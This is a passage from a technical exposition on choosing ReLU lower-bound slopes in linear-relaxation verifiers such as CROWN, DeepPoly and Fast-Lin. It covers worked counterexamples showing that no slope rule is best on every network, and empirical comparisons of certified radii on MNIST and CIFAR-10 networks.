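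- On [−1, 0.5], the parallel slope is ⅓. The bound is z/3 − z/2 = −z/6, which falls to −1/12 at z = 0.5.
- On [−1, 1], the parallel slope is ½, and the bound is exactly 0.

If the interval grows further, to [−1, 2], the slope rises to ⅔ and the bound worsens to −1/6. The parallel slope changes continuously with l and u, so here the bound gradually improves and then worsens.

The zero and identity rules don't have this problem at a single unstable neuron. Widening the interval doesn't change their lower line, and it can't lower the upper line anywhere on the old interval because the ReLU is convex. The improvement with the other two rules therefore comes entirely from the change in α.

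### Binary search over the perturbation size

These reversals matter when a verifier searches for a certified radius. Zhang and colleagues note that the lines depend on l and u, which change with the radius, so the final bound is difficult to write as an explicit formula in the radius. Like Fast-Lin, CROWN therefore uses a binary search, which tries a larger radius after a success and a smaller one after a failure. The search finds the largest radius the method can prove only if every radius below it succeeds and every radius above it fails.

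The boxes in such a search all have the same centre, so the midpoint of a first-layer neuron's interval stays fixed and its minimum-area slope never switches between 0 and 1. The slope can switch at neurons in later layers.

A small network shows how. It has one input x between −ε and ε, and one first-layer neuron y₁ = ReLU(x − 1). The next layer receives both x and y₁ and computes

z = x + 2y₁ − 0.1.

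The property to prove is that F = ReLU(z) − z + 0.5 is positive. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, F is always at least 0.5, and the property holds at every radius.

Up to ε = 1, the neuron y₁ is always off. For larger ε it is unstable, and its upper line raises the upper bound on z faster than the lower bound falls. The midpoint of z's interval therefore rises from −0.1 and becomes positive once ε exceeds 1.1.

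| Radius ε | Bounds on z | Slope chosen at z | Lower bound on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [−0.6, 0.4] | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | [−1.1, 0.9] | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1.2 | [−1.3, 1.5] | 1 | 0.5 |

The proof succeeds for every radius ε below 0.6, fails from 0.6 to just below 1.1, and succeeds above 1.1. A binary search that starts at ε = 1 fails there, moves down and converges to 0.6. One that starts at ε = 2 succeeds and keeps moving up.

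Both searches give valid results. A proof for ε = 1.2 covers every smaller box, including the one for ε = 1, where the direct attempt failed. The only danger is that a search may report a much smaller radius than the method could prove.

A verifier can avoid some of this loss by reusing slopes. In this example, the bound at ε = 1 rises from −0.4 to 0.5 when the verifier uses the slopes from ε = 1.2.

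The same applies when a verifier splits a box into pieces. One piece may get a worse bound than the whole box did, but the bound for the whole box still holds on every piece, so the verifier can keep the better of the two bounds.

### The rule in current software

The minimum-area rule is still a common default in 2026. It is the "adaptive" option in the auto_LiRPA library, which is the default there for ReLUs. LeCates and Wu report that auto_LiRPA computes bounds for α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in the two most recent editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

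MathWorks' *outputBoundsOptions* documents an interface, new in release R2026a, that lets MATLAB users call auto_LiRPA. Its default method is CROWN, and its default ReLU setting is also "adaptive". These defaults take effect only when the program runs, and a newly created options object shows an empty field for the ReLU setting. A user can therefore get minimum-area slopes without seeing the rule's name.

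Luna, written in C++, also runs plain CROWN by default. It uses the identity line when u ≥ |l| and the zero line otherwise. When a user asks for optimised slopes, Luna starts tuning from these values.

The auto_LiRPA manual describes the rule incorrectly. According to the manual, the "adaptive" option uses a lower slope of 1 when the upper slope is "greater than one" and a lower slope of 0 otherwise. But the upper slope at an unstable neuron is

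s = u/(u + |l|),

which is always less than 1. Read literally, the description would make "adaptive" identical to the zero rule. The manual also lists a "reversed-adaptive" option, which swaps the two choices, and the same reading would make that identical to the identity rule. Both would then duplicate options that the library already has under other names. MathWorks repeats the same wording.

The correct threshold is ½, since s > ½ exactly when u > |l|. The manual itself describes "adaptive" as the CROWN-Ada rule from the CROWN paper, which compares u with |l|.

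The original CROWN code sends ties to identity, as the paper does. In *bound_crown.py*, Zhang (2018) compares the absolute values of the two limits directly, without using the upper slope, and sets the lower slope to 0 if |l| is greater than u and to 1 otherwise. One comment in the file has the condition backwards, with the identity line applying when |l| is greater than u, but the line of code below it is correct. The boundlab code also sends ties to identity, because it uses slope 1 whenever the midpoint is at least zero.

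### Slopes of 0 and 1 in cryptographic proofs

Restricting the slope to 0 or 1 has a different advantage in PANDA, a system for companies that want to prove a network robust without revealing its weights (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, *Certified but Private*, 2026). The network's owner runs CROWN privately and then produces a zero-knowledge proof that each step was valid. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without disclosing the private data behind it.

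For each ReLU's lower line, the owner has to show that the slope a is permitted and that the line passes through the origin. PANDA checks the slope with the equation

a(a − 1) = 0,

whose only solutions are 0 and 1. Equations like this fit easily into the proof system, which works natively with sums and products. The parallel slope would fail the check. Zhong and colleagues note that PANDA could support any slope from 0 to 1, as optimised slopes require, but the owner would then have to prove that the slope lies in that range by a separate method based on lookup tables.

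The equation does not show that the owner followed the minimum-area rule, and it doesn't need to, because both slopes give a valid bound at every unstable neuron. Zhong and colleagues cite CROWN's comparison of u with |l| as a recommendation, and the owner can choose the other slope wherever it gives a tighter result.

On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, producing a proof took 226 seconds on average and checking it took under 10 seconds. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. Zhong and colleagues timed a version without the cryptographic steps that hide the weights. They expect those steps to increase proving time by a small constant factor.

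## Why no rule based only on a neuron's input range wins on every network

The ideal lower slope is 1 for the objective ReLU(z) − z and ½ for ReLU(z) − z/2, both of which appeared in the discussion of the minimum-area rule. They belong to a family of objectives in which any slope from 0 to 1 can be ideal while the neuron's pre-activation bounds stay the same. A rule based only on those bounds gives the same slope for the whole family, so it misses the ideal slope for almost every objective in it.

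### One range, many ideal slopes

The family is

F(z) = ReLU(z) − cz, with 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 and l ≤ z ≤ u.

A ReLU network can compute F with two hidden neurons. The first, y₁ = ReLU(z), is unstable. The second, y₂ = ReLU(z + |l|), is always active because z + |l| is never negative, so y₂ = z + |l| and the output y₁ − cy₂ + c|l| equals F. A two-class classifier whose first score is y₁ + c|l| + δ, for a small positive δ, and whose second score is cy₂ has margin F + δ.

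For positive z, F equals (1 − c)z, and for negative z it equals c|z|. Neither is ever negative and F(0) = 0, so the true minimum is 0 and the classifier always picks the first class. The verifier, however, replaces ReLU(z) with αz and gets

F(z) ≥ (α − c)z.

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end of the interval. If α is greater than c, that is z = l, and if α is less than c, it is z = u. The certified minimum is therefore

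−max((α − c)|l|, (c − α)u),

which is 0 only when α = c. On the interval [−1, 2], where the parallel slope is ⅔, the rules give these certified minima:

| Rule | c = 0 | c = ⅔ | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4/3 | −2 |
| Identity | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Parallel | −2/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Minimum area (picks identity) | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |

Each of the three fixed slopes is exact in one column and inexact in the other two. The minimum-area rule selects the identity in every column because u is greater than |l| and its area formula doesn't include c.

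### No slope dominates another

The same construction works against any rule that computes α from l and u alone, because we can build the network with a value of c different from the rule's α. The slope c then gives a lower bound of 0, which is the exact minimum, while the rule's slope gives a negative bound. If δ is smaller than that shortfall, the rule fails to prove a true property that slope c would have proved. The shortfall has no limit in absolute size, since multiplying the output weights by 1,000 also multiplies the shortfall by 1,000.

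It also follows that, of any two different slopes, neither is at least as good as the other on every network. Setting c equal to either slope makes that slope strictly better.

Giving the rule the ranges of all the hidden neurons wouldn't help, because the range of y₂ is [0, u + |l|] for every c. The first-layer weights don't depend on c either. Since c appears only in the output layer, a rule has to depend on how the network uses the neuron's output.

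### The parallel slope has the smallest worst loss

Call the distance between the true and certified minimum the loss. For a fixed α, the loss is largest at one end of the range of c. It is α|l| at c = 0 and (1 − α)u at c = 1, so the worst loss over the family is

max(α|l|, (1 − α)u).

This is the worst-case gap G(α), which the parallel slope minimises.

That protects against the worst network in the family but doesn't make the parallel slope best on every network. The zero rule has the smallest loss when c is below s(1 − s), identity when c is above 1 − s(1 − s), and parallel when c is in between. On [−1, 2] the two thresholds are 2/9 and 7/9.

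In a real network, c can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1, because the other weights can have any size or sign. If c is negative, the true minimum of F is at z = l, so the loss is α|l| and the zero rule is exact. If c is greater than 1, the true minimum is at z = u, so the loss is (1 − α)u and the identity rule is exact. The parallel slope is not the best choice in either case.

Which rule has the smallest average loss therefore depends on how c is distributed. If c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is

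α²|l|/2 + (1 − α)²u/2,

which is smallest at α = s, the parallel slope. If instead c is below 0 half the time and above 1 half the time, the average loss is

(α|l| + (1 − α)u)/2.

This is smallest at α = 1 when u > |l| and at α = 0 when u < |l|, which is the minimum-area rule.

| Average loss on [−1, 2] | Zero | Parallel | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| c spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
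| c below 0 or above 1, equally often | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The parallel and minimum-area rules are both reasonable, but they make different assumptions about the rest of the network. The verifier can't determine from a neuron's pre-activation bounds which assumption is more accurate.

### Neurons that share inputs

In a larger network, z is a weighted sum of many inputs, and the other neurons usually don't subtract an exact multiple of it. Take an unstable neuron in the first hidden layer with

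z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and suppose its output has coefficient 1 in the objective. After the verifier has replaced all the other neurons by their lines, the rest of the objective is −(v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ) plus a constant. Each input with a nonzero weight now has its own version of c, the ratio cᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ. The coefficient of xᵢ in the final formula is wᵢ(α − cᵢ).

To minimise the formula, the verifier moves each input to one end of its range. If cᵢ is greater than α, it chooses the end where wᵢxᵢ is largest, and if cᵢ is less than α, the end where wᵢxᵢ is smallest. At the resulting corner of the box,

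z = u − p(u − l),

where p is the share of the width u − l that comes from inputs with ratios below α. Since α multiplies z in the formula, raising α improves the bound as long as z is positive at that corner. As α rises, p rises and z falls, reaching zero when

p = u/(u − l) = s.

The best slope is therefore the s-quantile of the ratios, with each ratio weighted by how much its input contributes to the width. If that quantile is below 0 or above 1, the best permitted slope is 0 or 1, respectively. The pre-activation bounds determine s, but the ratios depend on the other neurons and on the weights in later layers.

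In DeepPoly's example network, the upper line at y₂ contributes −½x₁ + ½x₂ − 1 to the lower bound on z₄ = y₁ − y₂. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂, the ratios for y₁ are ½ and −½, and each input contributes half the width. With s = ½, every point between −½ and ½ satisfies the condition, so all permitted slopes up to ½ are equally good. This agrees with the earlier direct calculation, where the bound stayed at −2 up to α₁ = ½ and then fell.

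The ratios also depend on the slopes chosen at other unstable neurons. Let y₁ = ReLU(z) and y₂ = ReLU(−z), with z again in [−1, 2]. Their sum is |z|, whose minimum is 0. With lower slopes α₁ and α₂, the verifier gets

y₁ + y₂ ≥ (α₁ − α₂)z,

which is exact whenever the two slopes are equal.

| Rule | α₁ | α₂ | Lower bound on \|z\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parallel | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
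| Minimum area | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second neuron's input ranges over [−2, 1], so the minimum-area rule gives it slope 0 while giving the first neuron slope 1. Each choice minimizes the area at its own neuron, but together they give the worst bound of the four slope combinations.

### One neuron, several objectives

A classifier's margins over different rival classes can need different slopes at the same neuron. Suppose the neuron's input z lies in [−1, 2], and the correct class leads one rival by ReLU(z) + ½ and another by ReLU(z) − z + ½. Both margins are always at least ½. If the verifier uses the same slope α for both, its lower bounds are ½ − α and ½ − 2(1 − α). The first is positive only if α is below ½, and the second only if α is above ¾, so no single slope proves that both margins are positive. Using slope 0 for the first margin and slope 1 for the second gives the exact minimum of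 ½ for each.

Conflicts like this can also arise within the proof of a single margin, because the verifier treats the bounds on later neurons as objectives too. Let y = ReLU(z), with z in [−1, 2], and let a second-layer neuron compute r = ReLU(y). The final objective is

2y − r − z,

with always-on neurons carrying y and z forward. Since y is never negative, r equals y, and the objective is really y − z, whose minimum is 0.

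For the lower limit on r's input, slope 0 at the first neuron is best. It gives a limit of 0, which makes r stable and reduces the objective to y − z. For the objective itself, slope 1 is then exact. A verifier that uses the same slope in both calculations can't reach 0:

- Slope 0 keeps r stable but gives a final bound of −2.
- Slope 1 lets r's input appear to fall to −1, so r becomes unstable and its upper line adds error. The final bound is −1.
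- The parallel slope, ⅔, gives about −0.83.
- The best single slope, about 0.78, gives about −0.56.

Interval arithmetic would also show that r is stable here. In general, though, an early neuron's slope can affect several later bounds, and the best slope for one may be poor for another.

### How the parallel rule's error grows with depth

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, studies how the parallel rule's loss depends on a network's weights and depth. The first result bounds this loss for any layered network. As in Fast-Lin, the final upper and lower linear functions differ by the same amount at every input, and the strip heights and the neurons' coefficients determine that amount. At the input where the lower function is smallest, the network's true output is at most this amount above it. The certified minimum is therefore at most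 this amount below the true minimum.

For the family ReLU(z) − cz, the limit is the height of one strip, s|l|. The parallel rule's loss reaches that limit at c = 0 and c = 1, so the result can't be improved without more information about the network.

Tang also shows that some loss is unavoidable on average, even for a single layer without constant terms. The input x₀ at the centre of the box comes from a standard normal distribution, and each coordinate can change by up to ε. For a neuron with weight vector w, the expected loss in the lower bound on its output is at least

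(Φ(εκ) − ½) ‖w‖₂ (εκ − 1/(εκ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector, and κ is the sum of the absolute weights divided by ‖w‖₂. With d inputs, κ ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all the weights have the same size. The formula is informative only if ε is greater than 1/κ. Above that threshold, the guaranteed loss grows with the perturbation, the size of the weights and how evenly they are spread.

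The objective here is a single ReLU output, the case c = 0. The zero rule would give an exact lower bound, so the looseness in this result comes from the parallel slope, not from linear bounds in general. The upper bound on the output is always exact.

For deeper networks, Tang makes stronger assumptions: the pre-activation bounds come from interval arithmetic, every layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, no weight is negative, and there are no constant terms. Under these conditions, the parallel rule is exact on any part of the network that starts after the first layer, taking the interval bounds on that part's inputs as the region. Any other slope rule would be exact there too, because the first layer's ReLU outputs can't be negative, so no later weighted sum can be negative and every later neuron is stable.

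The error from the first layer passes through the rest of the network. Tang sets every weight to 1/dᵖ, so each later layer adds up d copies of the error and divides by dᵖ, which multiplies the error by d¹⁻ᵖ.

- If p > 1, the error shrinks. After m layers it is at most (ε/2)d^(−m(p−1)).
- If p < 1, the average error over normally distributed inputs grows without limit as layers are added, provided ε > 1/√d.

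With 100 neurons per layer, for example, the error shrinks by a factor of 10 at each later layer when p = 1.5 and grows by a factor of 10 when p = 0.5. Tang calls this a phase transition.

The network's output scales by the same factor as the error, so the error stays the same fraction of the output range. All the first-layer neurons in this network are identical. If they are unstable and the true output ranges from 0 to U, the parallel rule's lower bound is −(1 − s)U at any depth. The zero rule gives the exact lower bound of 0 for every p and every depth.

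Finally, Tang uses the growing network to show that substituting back through more layers can make a bound worse. If the verifier stops at a layer after the first and uses interval bounds there, it gets the exact answer. If it continues to the network's inputs, the parallel lines in the first layer allow negative ReLU outputs, and the bound can be worse by any chosen amount.

This too comes from the choice of slope. With interval pre-activation bounds and the zero rule, going back another layer can't loosen the result, because a lower line of 0 is no worse than the interval's lower limit for an unstable neuron, and the upper line never rises above the interval's upper limit. Tang's own algorithm avoids the problem by computing both kinds of pre-activation bound and keeping the tighter one.

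### When tight lines at each neuron make a tight network

The same question arises for sigmoid networks, but because the sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function, a verifier usually has to choose both the upper and the lower line. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes neuron-wise tightness, which judges the lines at one neuron, from network-wise tightness, which judges the final bounds on the outputs. Lines are network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output.

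Their small example has the same first layer as DeepPoly's, with sigmoids in place of ReLUs. The property holds if the difference between the two outputs is positive. Least-area lines bound this difference in [−0.079, 6.073], which includes negative values, so they don't prove the property. Tangents at the two ends of each neuron's interval leave much more area, but they prove the property with bounds of [0.177, 5.817]. A numerical search found a mixture of both kinds of line that gives tighter bounds of [0.307, 5.693].

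On 20 sigmoid image classifiers, Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared three verifiers with different rules for choosing lines. VeriNet, which minimises area, had the largest average certified radius on 13 networks, and DeepCert had the largest on the other seven. Their average radii differed by at most about 3%. To explain the differences, the researchers compared the ranges that the two verifiers computed for the hidden neurons in two of the networks. In each network, the ranges from the verifier with the larger average radius became narrower than the other's as the calculation moved through the layers.

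They then give conditions under which choosing lines neuron by neuron is enough:

- Each input affects all the first-layer neurons in the same direction.
- No weight after the first layer is negative.

Under these conditions, one corner of the input box brings every neuron to its lower limit at once. A lower line that is exact at z = l therefore introduces no error at this corner, which is the one that matters for the bound. The paper's rule chooses the line with the least area among those that are exact at z = l. For an unstable ReLU, this is the zero line, even when the minimum-area rule would choose the identity line.

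However, the theorem covers each output separately, while robustness depends on the difference between two outputs. The classifier built from ReLU(z) − cz satisfies both conditions because its output weights are 1 and c. The zero slope gives the best lower bound on the first score, but its lower bound on the margin is δ − cu. Slope c gives the margin's exact minimum, δ. Bounding the margin directly introduces the weight −c, which breaks the second condition. The theorem therefore guarantees the best result only for a verifier that compares the lowest value of one score with the highest value of the other.

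The paper's tool, NeWise, found larger average certified radii than all three rivals on all 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, by up to 96%. However, restricting the weights hurts accuracy, which was only around 40% on CIFAR-10. On ordinary networks, which have both positive and negative weights, NeWise beat VeriNet and DeepCert on all 11 convolutional networks but lost to both on all nine fully connected ones, by 5% to 12%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to satisfying the conditions because their neurons share weights. They say that one generally can't predict which method will be most precise on fully connected networks with mixed weights.

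*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of why minimising area often works. It states that the lines that are tightest for each neuron remain tightest through one layer of propagation. This is true if "tightest" means having the smallest average gap. When a layer adds up several neurons, the average gap of the sum is the weighted sum of the neurons' average gaps, so minimising each one also minimises the total.

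A verifier outputs the minimum of its linear function, not the average. For ReLU(z) on [−1, 2], the identity line has the smallest average gap from ReLU, but its minimum is −1. The zero line has the exact minimum of ReLU, 0, despite its larger average gap.

A comparison of VeriNet with DeepCert also shows that the method that does better overall can do worse on some networks. On convolutional networks with four or five layers, the two methods' certified radii differed by less than 1%. With six layers, VeriNet's were smaller in all nine comparisons, by about 7% to 16%. Over a larger set of tests, VeriNet did better in 78% of cases.

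The same disagreement has arisen over max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of several inputs. A ReLU, max(z, 0), is a simple case in which one of the inputs is a constant. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* proves that a linear bound leaves the least volume when it is as tight as possible at the midpoint of the input range. The paper's tool, Ti-Lin, therefore uses the input with the highest midpoint as the lower bound. For max(z, 0), this is the minimum-area rule.

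Max-pooling also requires choosing an upper bound, because no single upper plane is lowest everywhere. In *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues argue that minimising the volume at each neuron ignores how neurons in successive layers interact. Their tool, MaxLin, chooses the upper plane that minimises the volume for a ReLU layer and the pooling layer after it, taken together. They report improvements of up to 49.26% over an earlier version of Ti-Lin.

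Xiao, Chen and colleagues reply that MaxLin's advantage depends on each ReLU having a single, inexact upper line. If the verifier has split the ReLUs into their on and off cases, each ReLU is represented exactly, and Ti-Lin's planes give tighter results. Xiao, Chen and colleagues report improvements of up to 28.6% over MaxLin. The better plane for a pooling neuron thus depends on how the verifier has treated the ReLUs before it, which can't be determined from the pooling neuron's own input range.

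## How far apart the rules are on trained networks

The weights of the networks in the previous section were chosen to make each rule perform badly. Training doesn't produce weights that way, so we need experiments to find out how much the rule matters in practice. A fair experiment keeps the upper lines and back-substitution the same across verifiers and changes only the lower slope.

### Verifiers with equal bounds

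Fast-Lin and DeepZ both use the parallel rule and compute the same bounds. CROWN and DeepPoly both use the minimum-area rule and compute the same bounds except when u = |l|. Comparing a verifier from one pair with a verifier from the other therefore compares the two rules, even when the programs share little code.

Fast-Lin and DeepZ agree because both enclose each unstable neuron in the same strip of height s|l|. Singh and colleagues ran both on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons in six layers. The two methods proved the same share of images robust at every perturbation size, though DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

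*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) treats DeepZ, Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter's method and Neurify as a single relaxation. Neurify fits this group less exactly than the others. According to *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021), it keeps a lower and an upper formula for each neuron's input, computes a range for each formula, and relaxes each over its own range. In the first hidden layer the two formulas are identical, so they get the same slope. In later layers the formulas differ, so the slopes generally do too. A comparison between Neurify and DeepPoly therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the lower slope.

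### Certified radii with Fast-Lin and CROWN

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they introduced CROWN. They reused the fully connected networks and 100 test images from the Fast-Lin experiments, skipped the images that a network misclassified, and averaged the certified radius over the rest. They measured each image's radius against three other classes: the runner-up, a random class and the class the network scored lowest. They also used three distances: ℓ∞, the largest change to any pixel, which gives the box used so far; ℓ₂, the Euclidean length of the change; and ℓ₁, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

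Six networks, three rivals and three distances make 54 comparisons, and the minimum-area rule had the larger average radius in all of them. These are the results for ℓ∞ and the runner-up class:

| Network (layers × neurons) | Radius, parallel | Radius, minimum area | Gain | Average successful attack | Time, parallel | Time, minimum area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.02256 | 0.02467 | 9.4% | 0.0856 | 0.16 s | 0.13 s |
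| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.01830 | 0.02114 | 15.5% | 0.1037 | 0.81 s | 1.33 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.00715 | 0.00861 | 20.4% | 0.0864 | 1.54 s | 3.23 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00137 | 0.00167 | 21.9% | 0.0095 | 18.2 s | 33.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.00075 | 0.00094 | 25.3% | 0.0077 | 27.6 s | 47.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00119 | 0.00148 | 24.4% | 0.0102 | 9.0 s | 16.2 s |

Across all the distances and rival classes, the gain was 7.6% to 9.5% with two layers, 14.6% to 16.6% with three, and 18.2% to 21.9% with four. On the CIFAR-10 networks it was about 22% to 28%.

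The layer counts include the output layer, so the two-layer network has only one hidden layer. That layer's pre-activation bounds are exact and don't depend on the rule, so the whole gain comes from the lower lines in the final back-substitution. With more hidden layers, the early slopes also affect the later pre-activation bounds, and by four layers the gain has roughly doubled. The trend is less clear among the CIFAR-10 networks, which differ in width as well as depth.

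In the deeper networks, the gain was also larger for more distant rival classes. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network with the ℓ∞ norm, it was 25.3% for the runner-up, 26.7% for a random class and 28.4% for the least likely class. This is probably because a more distant rival allows a larger radius, which makes more neurons unstable, so the choice of lower slope affects more neurons.

The minimum-area rule took about 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the parallel rule on networks with more than one hidden layer. This is close to the expected increase, since the parallel rule needs only one set of coefficients for the two bounds. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as less than twofold, which is true for every network except the four-layer one. With a single hidden layer there are no intermediate bounds to speed up, and CROWN was slightly faster than Fast-Lin. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) point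 out in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that the two rules also have the same complexity if interval arithmetic supplies all the pre-activation bounds.

A 20% gain is small compared with the gap that remains between the proofs and the attacks. On the four-layer MNIST network with ℓ∞ and a random rival class, the better rule raised the average proven radius from 0.00823 to 0.00997, while the attacks needed an average change of 0.130 to succeed. The true average radius lies between these proven values and the attack average. The better rule closed only about 1.4% of that gap. CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the safe radius and not a proven bound, was 0.079. If that is roughly right, most of the gap comes from loose proofs rather than weak attacks.

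These are averages, so they don't show which rule did better on each image. The parallel rule could have done better on some, so a user who needs a proof for a particular input has a reason to try both.

### Images proved by DeepZ and DeepPoly

Singh and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation and counted how many images each verifier could prove. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset, without those that the network misclassified. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was far ahead:

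| Network | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Perturbation | Proved, parallel | Proved, minimum area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, medium | 9 | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, big | 4 | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 6 | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 9 | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, big | 7 | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

A 20% gain in radius is compatible with differences of 20 to 23 percentage points in the share of images proved. If many images have certified radii just below the chosen perturbation, a modest increase in radius is enough to move them from unproved to proved. The gap would be small at a much smaller perturbation, where both verifiers would prove nearly every image, and at a much larger one, where both would prove almost none.

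On the small and medium MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues also counted the neurons that each verifier classified as unstable. DeepPoly had fewer at every perturbation size, which is direct evidence that its lower-bound slopes improve the pre-activation bounds of later layers as well as the final calculation.

Running time depends on the implementation as well as the rule. DeepPoly was up to seven times faster than DeepZ on the fully connected networks but slower on the large convolutional ones, which differs from the pattern of Fast-Lin and CROWN. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a few neurons in the layer before, and DeepZ's data structure takes better advantage of this.

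The difference in precision is also smaller on the large convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues trained these with DiffAI, a method for improving a network's provable robustness.

| Network trained with DiffAI | Perturbation | Proved, parallel | Proved, minimum area | Time, parallel | Time, minimum area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
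| MNIST, 34,688 neurons | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 neurons | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 neurons | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

The second row is an exception to Singh and colleagues' statement that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks. With at most 100 images, one percentage point is about one image, so this result alone would mean little. But DeepZ was also slightly ahead at some perturbation sizes on two smaller convolutional networks. On an MNIST network with 3,604 neurons, DeepZ proved slightly more for perturbations up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it proved 53% and DeepPoly proved 70%. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, DeepZ was slightly ahead at 0.008 and behind at 0.012.

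All three networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotope bounds like those DeepZ computes, so their weights may have adapted to such bounds. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but DeepPoly did better overall on networks with the same architectures that were trained differently.

### Why the minimum-area rule usually does better

Zhu and colleagues work out when bounds like these are exact. Back-substitution in effect finds a worst case for the relaxed network, which consists of an input and values of z and y at every unstable neuron. If the real network produces the same values on that input, the worst case is real and the bound is exact.

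The condition at each neuron depends on which line the sign rule uses there. The upper line touches the ReLU only at the ends of the interval, so z must equal l or u. The parallel rule's lower line touches the ReLU only at zero, so z must be 0. The minimum-area rule's lower line matches the ReLU for all z ≤ 0 if its slope is 0 and for all z ≥ 0 if its slope is 1, so any z in that range satisfies the condition.

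The minimum-area rule always picks the line that matches the ReLU on the longer side of the input interval, as measured from 0. This line often adds no error, but when z falls on the shorter side, it adds more error than the parallel line would. The parallel line is exact only at z = 0, and there is no reason to expect a trained network's worst-case input to give exactly that value, so the parallel line nearly always adds some error. The measurements suggest that the error the minimum-area line avoids on the longer side usually outweighs the extra error it adds on the shorter side.

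### Where the zero and identity rules stand

Jovanović and colleagues compared a wider range of relaxations on a convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training. For each relaxation, they plotted the share of images proved robust at each perturbation size and measured the area under the curve. Each image counts toward the curve until the perturbation is large enough that its proof fails, so this area is proportional to the average certified radius.

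Interval arithmetic scored 0.73, the parallel rule 3.00 and the minimum-area rule 3.36. The minimum-area rule scored 12% higher than the parallel rule, a little below the 15% to 17% gain on the three-layer fully connected MNIST network.

They also tested the identity rule, under the name CROWN-1, and found it slightly looser than the minimum-area rule. The identity rule leaves more area at every neuron with |l| > u, but the two rules use the same slope wherever u > |l|, which may partly explain why the difference is small.

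The experiment shows only that the zero rule would score at least 1.76 on this network, which is too low a limit to rank it against the other three rules. The limit is the score of a relaxation called hBox, which replaces the output of each unstable neuron with the constant 0 or the constant u, according to the sign rule. The zero rule has the same lower line, and its upper line never rises above u on the interval, so it proves everything that hBox proves.

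### Running several methods and exchanging limits

If no rule is best in every case, a verifier can run more than one. The simplest way is to compute the final lower bound under each rule and keep the highest. Mazzucato and Urban's Libra, a tool for proving that a classifier's decision doesn't depend on a sensitive input such as gender, can also run DeepPoly, Neurify and interval-based methods side by side and share each method's bounds on each neuron with the others. This is called a reduced product.

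The earlier pair y₁ = ReLU(z) and y₂ = ReLU(−z), with z in [−1, 2], shows what the exchange adds. Suppose the next layer computes

p = y₁ + y₂ and q = y₁ − z,

where an always-on neuron carries z forward. Neither p nor q can be negative.

| Lower limit | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Minimum area | −1 | 0 |
| After exchange | −1/3 | 0 |

Each rule gives tighter bounds at one of the two neurons. After exchanging these bounds, both methods treat the ReLU at q as stable and use a narrower interval at p, so each continues with better bounds than it could find alone. Running the methods separately and keeping only the better final bound would miss this improvement.

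However, the exchange can also loosen the bound, because narrowing an interval can switch the minimum-area slope, as in the earlier example of ReLU(z) − z. A verifier can guard against this by also running each method separately and keeping its result.

Having fewer unstable neurons especially helps Libra, because Libra first divides the input space into regions and splits any region with too many of them. It then runs an exact but much slower analysis on the regions that remain. Mazzucato and Urban tested Libra on networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With the combined methods, it was more precise and faster than its earlier version. Some of the speedup came from a separate change to how the exact analysis shares work between processors. In one example, that change alone cut the exact analysis from about 22 minutes to 5.

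### Networks trained to have tight bounds

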